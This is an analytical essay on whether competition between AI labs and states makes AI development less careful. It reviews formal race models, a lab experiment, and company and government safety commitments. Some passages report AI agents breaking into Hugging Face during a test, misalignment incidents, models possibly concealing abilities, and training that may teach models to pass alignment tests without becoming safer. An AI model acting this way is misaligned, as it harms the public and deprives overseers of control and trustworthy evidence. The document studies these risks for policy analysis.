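In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) asks how much faster labs advance AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but is exposed to that level's dangers for longer.

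The comparison depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the accumulated danger. Under a common rule, all labs arrive later together and none falls behind. The only loss from delay is then the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month, so the labs keep slowing down until another month would reduce the danger by no more than that.

A lab that considers only its own interests weighs the delay differently. Arriving a month earlier saves it the same 0.25 percent and also improves its odds of commercial leadership, which is worth another 2.5 percent. It bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because a catastrophe would also hit the other two labs. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

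| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no commercial reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the first row of the table are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets how quickly safety research reduces risk using a judgment from the same example, that strict safety reviews would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and then sets the strength of commercial competition so that they choose to. The discount rate, the size of the prize and a doubling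 of compute every six months are also assumptions.

The 69-month and 6 percent results depend on all of this. They apply to the rule that would maximize the labs' combined payoff, which leaves out customers and the rest of the public. The 69-month result also requires labs to cut capability research almost to nothing for years while their computing power keeps doubling. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but its chance of catastrophe is still close to one half.

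Gan tests how far the results depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule still lowers it, to 3.8 percent, but the gain is smaller. If the chance is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no level of competition would lead the labs to choose the assumed 50 percent. Competition might still matter in those conditions, but this calibration could not describe its effect.

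The contest for leadership explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule when the danger is lower. It accounts for about 65 percent of the gap when the danger is 75 percent, but 44 percent when the danger is 25 percent, and harm to the other labs then becomes the larger cause. These shares are averages over the two orders in which Gan can remove the causes.

A lab that slows down alone lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule brings. A milder cut, to 10 percent, lowers the chance to 68 percent if one lab makes it and to 52 percent if all three do. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, too, rivals slow down when a firm convincingly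 commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals instead respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up when the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses.

More safety research does not slow the labs either. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs spend 75 percent of their compute on capability research instead of 50. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if the labs also followed a common speed limit. Gan therefore does not expect the White House Accord to slow the race, because it provides for audits but sets no speed limit.

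### Releasing too early or too late

Competition can also lead a company to release a technology too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows this in a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm has a technology that may be unsafe. It can release the technology immediately, which reveals to everyone whether it is safe, or spend the first period on private tests that give an imperfect answer. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. If the technology turns out to be unsafe, the firm can withdraw it and prevent further harm.

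If private tests are reliable, two competing firms can learn safely anything that an early release would teach them. If they decided jointly, they would wait. Each may still release early to take market share before the other does. The temptation is stronger when being first brings a larger advantage, and when the two technologies have similar flaws. A head start has its full value only if both products prove safe, because only then is there a rival to keep out, and both are more likely to prove safe when the technologies are similar.

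If private tests are poor and the technologies are much alike, a firm can learn nearly everything about safety by watching its rival's release. Each firm then prefers that the other release first, and they may release later than would be best for both. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms in the model go from releasing too early to releasing too late. At still higher risk, the distortion disappears because neither firm would release early even if they decided together.

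The result depends on firms being able to withdraw a faulty product. A company can switch off a hosted chatbot, but it cannot recall open weights, and it would have no second period after an irreversible catastrophe. In such cases, a rival's release is a poor way to learn about danger, and the finding that firms may be too cautious is much weaker.

### Imitation and rivalry between states

The models so far assume that competitors calculate their best response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that developers copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. If a large prize is close, a population of unsafe developers does worse than a population of safe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour still spreads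 unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

For developers who gain 50 percent in speed by being unsafe, the two limits on risk are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the speed is worth the risk to them, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would do harm. That warning is based only on the developers' own gains and losses, so it does not hold where the public would bear much of the damage. Between the limits, developers would all do better to be safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe, and regulation would help. Above 0.78, they choose safety without regulation. When the prize is far off, regular income along the way matters more than winning, and safe developers do better. It can also be stable for all developers to be safe or for all to be unsafe at the same level of risk, as happens across a wide range in the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*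 (2026).

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races between states without Armstrong's assumption that the highest score always wins. It adds a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is ahead by 0.1, its chance of winning is about 52 percent when m is 1 and over 99 percent when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because being slightly less careful then greatly raises a state's chance of winning. The race also becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can contribute to the disaster, because each state then relies on the other to do part of the safety work.

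*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the state that is behind can catch up over time. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not gamble on a risky technology unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer than a close race. Between bitter rivals, a laggard that is fairly close will cut corners on safety to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In this model, whether American export controls on chips make the contest safer would therefore depend on how far behind China is and how hostile the two governments are.

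### Where the models disagree

Models differ on whether adding competitors makes the race riskier. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, it does. A year earlier, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) had found that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone less reckless.

In the earlier model, the chance of catastrophe depends on the least careful competitor, whether or not it wins. All competitors end up equally careless, because anyone more careful than the rest can take less care without adding to the danger. A competitor that is less careful than the others does add to the danger, and its gain from doing so is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors. That fraction is 1/4 for two competitors, 2/9 for three and 4/25 for five. With many competitors, a small advantage seldom changes who wins,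 but the competitor that seeks it endangers itself almost as much as it would with fewer. Two is the most dangerous number of competitors if the most reckless one values winning less than avoiding catastrophe.

Armstrong's model works the other way. As teams join, the gain from a small advantage stays the same, but the danger to a careless team shrinks, because its carelessness matters only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win. Even in this model, adding teams can lower the risk. When μ is 5, e is one half and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because a larger group is more likely to include a team strong enough to win safely.

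In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms must spend scarce resources on safety, whereas competitors in Polborn's model lose nothing directly by showing restraint. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each lab is responsible for a smaller share of it as more labs join. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of danger, the commercial incentive to race peaks at three labs, but total risk still rises up to five labs, the largest number for which Gan calculated it.

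The choice between these assumptions depends largely on whether a developer can cause a disaster without winning the race. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which suggests that a developer can.

Openness about capabilities increases the danger in most of Armstrong's cases, but it helps firms pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain part of this difference. When states learn how far apart they are, they take more care over safety if the gap is wide and less if it is narrow. The danger added by narrow gaps outweighs the safety gained from wide ones only if a tiny lead decides the race, as it does in Armstrong's model. When luck matters more, the race is safer if each side knows both sides' capabilities than if it knows only its own.

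The rest of the difference comes from timing. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch a cheat and respond. Leading AI companies already learn roughly where they stand from one another's public releases. Inspecting their unreleased models might therefore add little to this harmful knowledge and do much to expose cheating, though it could also reveal that a supposed leader was about to be overtaken.

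**Open publication.** Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, because its findings would speed up everyone. If labs publish late or hold some findings back, some of the competition returns. Foreign rivals that publish nothing could also use everything the others released.

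Choi and colleagues' model gives a reason to worry about partial openness. Sharing methods makes technologies more alike, and this similarity encourages developers to release prematurely as long as the first to market keeps an advantage. Gan's ideal openness removes that advantage, but releasing open weights probably doesn't, since a developer can publish a model and keep its best methods to itself.

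In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more money or compute always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below a critical level, but more dangerous if the number is above it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that policy might therefore limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The direction of the effect on safety depends on whether reaching AGI is a good bet for the firms, and experts disagree about that.

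Similarly, better safety research can reduce risk less than expected because labs respond by moving faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their pace, but they speed up, and it falls only to 66 percent. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, such offsetting can cancel or even reverse the benefit, because states are tempted to deploy more powerful versions of a technology when it becomes safer. The reversal is possible only while competitors are holding back from the riskiest versions, since those already using them have no riskier versions to move to.

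The models disagree about whether a greater danger makes competitors more cautious. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes firms more willing to pace themselves. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it has no deterrent effect, because the catastrophe enters every competitor's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. The same is true in Abraham and colleagues' model once one country has accelerated.

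In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, so it has more reason to slow down when the danger is larger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A government has no such reason to stop if it believes its rival will cause a catastrophe either way.

### What a model can show

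All these models assume that taking care puts a competitor at a disadvantage in the race. Armstrong's model subtracts a team's safety from its score, and Gan's lowers a lab's odds of commercial success when it slows down. Because the models assume this disadvantage, they cannot show that safety work slows AI companies down in reality. Their predictions apply only to the residual that Dafoe describes, the safety that does not help a competitor win.

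The models also cannot supply the numbers. Nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry, and Gan's 75 percent is one group's judgment about one scenario. Even careful calculation offers less protection than it seems to. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, said he would stop the project if the chance of setting the atmosphere on fire were above about three in a million, and the calculated figure came out slightly lower.

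Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy". In any one simulation of the explosion, the air either ignites or does not, so the real uncertainty is whether the physicists chose the right simulation. An early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as predicted because the designers had treated one of the bomb's ingredients as nearly inert. A model of competition can also be wrong because it leaves out something that matters.

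Researchers can use a model to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Before Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did the algebra, few people would have guessed that competitors might be safer if they knew less. Models also let researchers compare policies while holding everything else constant, which is RAND's stated purpose for its model of the race between countries. And they make vague disputes more specific. For example, people who disagree about merging AI companies can ask whether a losing company could cause a catastrophe, which evidence could help answer.

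Some of the predictions can also be checked. If Armstrong and colleagues are right about well-informed competitors, a developer should become less careful as its lead shrinks. If Gan is right, companies that get better safety tools should use some of the benefit to go faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* implies that, between bitter rivals, a laggard should take fewer risks once it has caught up.

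## Whether competition has made AI developers less careful

Researchers have looked for these effects in a laboratory game, where they could set the prize and the danger. The companies' record matters more, but nobody controls the conditions the companies work under.

### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, put them in pairs and told each to act for a company racing towards "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either a Safe move of 1 step or an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 points in each round,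 and an Unsafe move always earned more than a Safe one.

At the end of the race, only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Two players who stayed safe for nine rounds would each earn 59 points. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Only the two higher settings could therefore produce a full race to the bottom, in which both players end up worse off. The temptation to play unsafe was strong at those settings because a lead of half a step was enough to win. Against a rival who always played safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds would raise a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 points,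 even at the highest setting.

Before collecting any data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and they expected a player's general appetite for gambling to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held, as players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both settings and their appetite for gambling did not predict unsafe play. The researchers later added a 10 percent setting, where players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. But that group played months after the others and included far more South Africans (69 percent, compared with 23 percent of the group whose maximum risk was 60 percent), and the difference in unsafe play is not statistically significant in regressions that control for players' backgrounds.

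The findings in the paper's title and summary come from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe play. When the race was about level and a player had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's previous move was unsafe rather than safe.

The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is much weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048, where the limit is 0.05), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's opening move. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead tended to be slightly more unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered, neither the rival's move (p = 0.057) nor the player's position (p = 0.064) has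 a significant effect. That analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, which reduces the estimated effect of the rival's move by more than half. Some of what looks like imitation may therefore be a difference between pairs.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, the model favours players who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. At 60 percent, it favours those who start unsafe and then copy. If real developers behave this way, the first few moves matter a great deal. But the researchers chose these strategies after seeing how people had played, so the model's fit to the data is not independent support for it.

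Two features of the design limit how well the results apply to AI. Every player had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment shows how people behave in a race but not whether they would be more careful without one. Reckless players also endangered only themselves, and only if they won, so anyone expecting to lose had little reason to be careful. An accident at a trailing AI company, by contrast, could hurt its rivals and the public. The experiment didn't test whether people would take more or less care if the danger were shared.

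Role-playing games offer looser evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The facilitators repeatedly saw races destabilise the simulated world. They also saw players reach international agreements that later came under strain. These are the facilitators' impressions, with no control group, so they are better evidence of how a race might go wrong than of how often it would.

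### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not meet that requirement, it would pause.

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates the precautions Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the risks from its models.

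Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests could no longer establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and stronger models would need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

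A company with no competitors would also struggle with ambiguous tests and safeguards that do not exist, but competition affects how a company responds to these problems. Under the old rule, a company without the required safeguard had to stop, and a company loses far more by stopping if others carry on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put this more directly in an interview with Time magazine that month, saying that it made little sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

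Version 3.0 also has an appendix on competitors. According to Time, Anthropic promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader likewise has reason to slow down when the danger is high. But the promise doesn't cover a close race, which is when Dafoe predicts the most pressure. Since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

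The later versions have not restored the promise. In version 3.1, issued in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, as any company is. The 2023 promise was valuable because it let employees, rivals and regulators know in advance what Anthropic would do. Version 3.2 did strengthen oversight by allowing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the risk reports and giving it a say in who conducts them.

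Anthropic's conduct looks more like a response to competitive pressure than a use of competition as an excuse, though the fit is imperfect. The company kept the precautions it could manage, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it says it introduced at reasonable cost. It also asked for rules that would bind every developer. But it gave up the promise before reaching the levels of capability at which the promise would have been hardest to keep, so it was responding partly to pressure it expected to face later.

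Some of Anthropic's other changes have no obvious connection with rivals. In October 2024, after completing a round of tests three days late, it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stricter security standard had to withstand, and in the same month it first put that standard's safeguards into use. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid delaying a product, or it may have found the original standard impractical. Its public log of changes does not show which.

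### OpenAI's adjustment clause and testing times

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards those abilities require. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

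A company following this clause acts somewhat like the players who start safe and then copy their rival. The clause could discourage a rival from releasing something reckless, if the rival would rather OpenAI stayed careful. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lead the others to become less careful too.

The argument for the clause is stronger for some dangers than others. If a rival has already released open weights that would help a novice make a pathogen, a second model with the same ability adds little risk, because a criminal can use the first. The argument is weaker when the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, because each carelessly run system adds its own chance of disaster.

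The clause shows that OpenAI expects rivals to affect its standards, but it does not show that OpenAI has lowered any of them. Reports about testing are better evidence of that. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to test new models from months to days. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, but some testers had less than a week with o3 in 2025. People familiar with the work told the newspaper that OpenAI was under pressure to keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

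The Washington Post had reported a similar case in 2024, when OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests rivalry, although a company without rivals could also rush tests to meet a launch date.

Shorter tests are not always worse, because a computer can do in a night what once took people weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less new testing. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Automation could make up for a shorter test only if it finds such abilities sooner.

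Rapid progress can also make test results outdated, even if nobody cuts the tests short. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped people with dangerous biology, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If competition sets the industry's pace, it makes even thorough tests less useful.

### What companies copy from one another

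The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Some of them had made their commitments depend on what competitors did. OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind have since said that they would support a slowdown or a pause, but only if other leading companies stopped too, and none has promised to go first. We would expect this in a stag hunt, but also if the executives were confident that the other companies would never stop.

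Precautions have also spread between companies. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a race to the top, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind's followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Anthropic also says that some companies have introduced filters like its own to block help with biological weapons.

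Developers adopted safety frameworks partly because of rivalry and partly because governments were asking for them. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

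Competitors have therefore copied documents and filters, which seldom make a company fall behind, while weakening the promise to pause, which could make it do so. Dafoe's idea of residual safety predicts this pattern. It is some of the best evidence that competition matters, though the promise to pause was also the hardest part of the policies to apply when tests were ambiguous.

Some restraint has been costly. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and the Future of Life Institute reports that companies judged such systems too consequential to release without strong restrictions. If only speed mattered, a company would have sold such a model to everyone at once. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But it had earlier dropped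 a broader ban on military work, as had OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Other delays were less voluntary. The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, within days of its release in June 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI, at the US government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners". These delays show that a government can secure time for testing, but they are little evidence of whether companies would take that time on their own.

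The slowdowns that followed the misalignment incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence of voluntary care. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by attempting tasks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) discusses these announcements but warns that outsiders have no settled way to measure the risk of AI systems escaping human control. For example, it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on published alignment tests.

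Anthropic had both the best safety grade and the commercial momentum in 2026, so a reputation for care evidently doesn't have to ruin a company. But competition over safety achieves less if customers judge safety by test scores, because developers then have a reason to improve the scores whether or not the models become safer.

### The grades of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The best overall grade was a C+. The existential safety grades measure how well a company is preparing for AI that could threaten human survival.

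| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

Four companies had lower overall grades than in the previous edition, and one had a higher grade. These changes are an imperfect measure of declining care, because the institute had added indicators on major safety incidents and military use. The reviewers also relied partly on a survey that xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer. A company that discloses little may deserve a low mark for openness without being as careless in its laboratories.

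Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its graders are prominent critics of the industry. The institute also funded Han's work on the laboratory race. Mistral complained to Axios that the grading method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the controls they need. Careful businesses can do that, but the defence fails for criminals who download the models. A grader's low expectations also cannot explain the retreat from pledges to pause, which anyone can check in the companies' documents.

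The three highest grades went to the three companies that sell the strongest models and compete most closely at the frontier, while Mistral, which is well behind them, came last. The ranking therefore does not support the simple view that the fiercest competition produces the least care. By Dafoe's account, a company with little chance of winning gains little by skipping a test, so something else probably explains much of Mistral's grade, such as a smaller budget, less concern about extreme risks or the openness of its models. The reviewers thought that the Chinese companies relied too much on government rules instead of their own safety policies.

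Laggards might also be cutting corners to catch up, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and as Fernández Domingos and Han suggest. A single set of grades can't separate this from the other explanations. It would help to know whether a company became more careful after it caught up. Meta's grade rose, but the index does not show that its competitive position had changed first.

### Letting outsiders in

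METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has seen more than the graders. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. All four companies took part, so rivals can evidently accept the same outside inspection, at least for a pilot.

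In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, *Risk Report* (2026), covering models that it had by mid-July. Its case about misalignment rests partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. In October, METR published its assessment of that case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

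The review was fairly light, based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto it. But Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process. Unpublished examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is relevant to the argument about competition because a safety case that relies on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic therefore has to improve its safeguards and tests at least as fast as its models, which is harder in a faster race. But the reviewers did not establish that rushing made Anthropic's evidence thin. The science is immature, and a company with no rivals might also have failed to rule out misalignment.

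The August report also disclosed mistakes. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had failed to notice in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other disclosures, including that unrestricted agents once had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. An unnoticed gap in the classifiers is not a deliberate trade of caution for speed. Haste may make such errors more likely, but so can complexity and ordinary carelessness.

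Competition clearly limited what METR could tell the public in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

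This is a rare case of a developer citing rivals as its reason for withholding safety evidence. The reason is plausible, since a description of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor do the same. It can also be both commercial and protective. Whatever the motive, the public must rely more on METR's judgement when the evidence is withheld. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

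### What the same companies would have done without rivals

We can't measure the effect of competition on a company because we don't know what it would have done without rivals, with the same technology and managers. As the race intensified between 2023 and 2026, models also became far more capable, tests became harder to interpret, and the American government lost interest in regulation. Any of these could have led a company to change its promises.

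Comparing a company's decisions over time gives only weak evidence about the effect of competition. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, then delayed training its next model in November, when it was commercially stronger. Competitive pressure could explain both decisions, but in the months between, agents had broken into Hugging Face and progress had sped up, so Anthropic also had new reasons to fear its own technology.

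Anthropic began as a rival to OpenAI, and its safety policy came before OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. Without competition, a single developer might have felt no pressure to shorten a test, but it would also have had no competitor's policy to copy and no rival to lose customers to after a scandal. We therefore cannot tell from the evidence whether rivalry has made the industry less careful overall. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that rivalry has weakened commitments to delay and limited what companies disclose.

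The strongest evidence would come from the companies' own records of which tests staff asked for before a release, which ones managers refused, and whether anyone mentioned a rival's launch date. AI developers have not named the customers or researchers they would have lost by waiting, whereas New York's governor could name companies that had left.

A common rule can also help distinguish real competitive pressure from an excuse. Before the White House Accord, a company could say that admitting outside evaluators would put it at a disadvantage. That objection is weaker now that all six signatories have promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic made its own commitment more than two weeks before the accord, and by mid-October it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). If another signatory still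 gives evaluators little access, competition with the other five will be a poor explanation.

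## Whether governments have lowered standards to compete

A government joins a race to the bottom when it relaxes its rules on AI, or on its own use of AI, at least partly because it fears that a rival will not keep similar rules. A government that repeals a safety rule only because its voters dislike regulation has also lowered a standard, but it would not restore the rule if a rival agreed to keep a similar one.

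### The Regulation Sacrifice

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that the national security benefit of each month gained outweighs any risk that oversight could remove. Governments that hold this belief plan to win first and write the rules later. Senator Ted Cruz expressed it in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Abiri asks whether deregulation provides the promised security, leaving aside whether AI development is an arms race. It can do so only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if arriving first adds more security than haste takes away.

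Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing models, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times China's computing capacity and nearly twelve times its private investment in AI, but methods spread through published weights and researchers who change jobs. The price of running a model of a given ability also dropped 280-fold in two years.

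The best reply is that votes on a website do not measure how much a lead of a few months helps an army or an intelligence service. A state whose model finds software flaws first can repair its own systems and break into other people's. The gap had also not closed by late 2026, and it could widen if AI speeds up AI research. Still, fast diffusion makes caution less risky, because a country that fell behind could catch up by the same routes.

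Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow developers down comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40 percent. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mainly on its capital markets, bankruptcy laws, immigration policy and labour markets, and much less on its digital rules. Abiri concedes that some regulation is costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

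These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is as fast as no regulation. Ten months is quick for a drug review, but it may be longer than America's lead over China in AI. In one of Abiri's own examples, Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. The delay supports Abiri's point that Chinese AI is not lawless, but it also shows how much time a review before release can take. A country gains less by racing for a short lead, but one slow review can more easily wipe out that lead.

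Many rules take developers little time to follow. A developer can publish a safety plan, report accidents and protect employees who raise concerns without stopping a training run, so a government that dropped these rules would barely speed up its developers.

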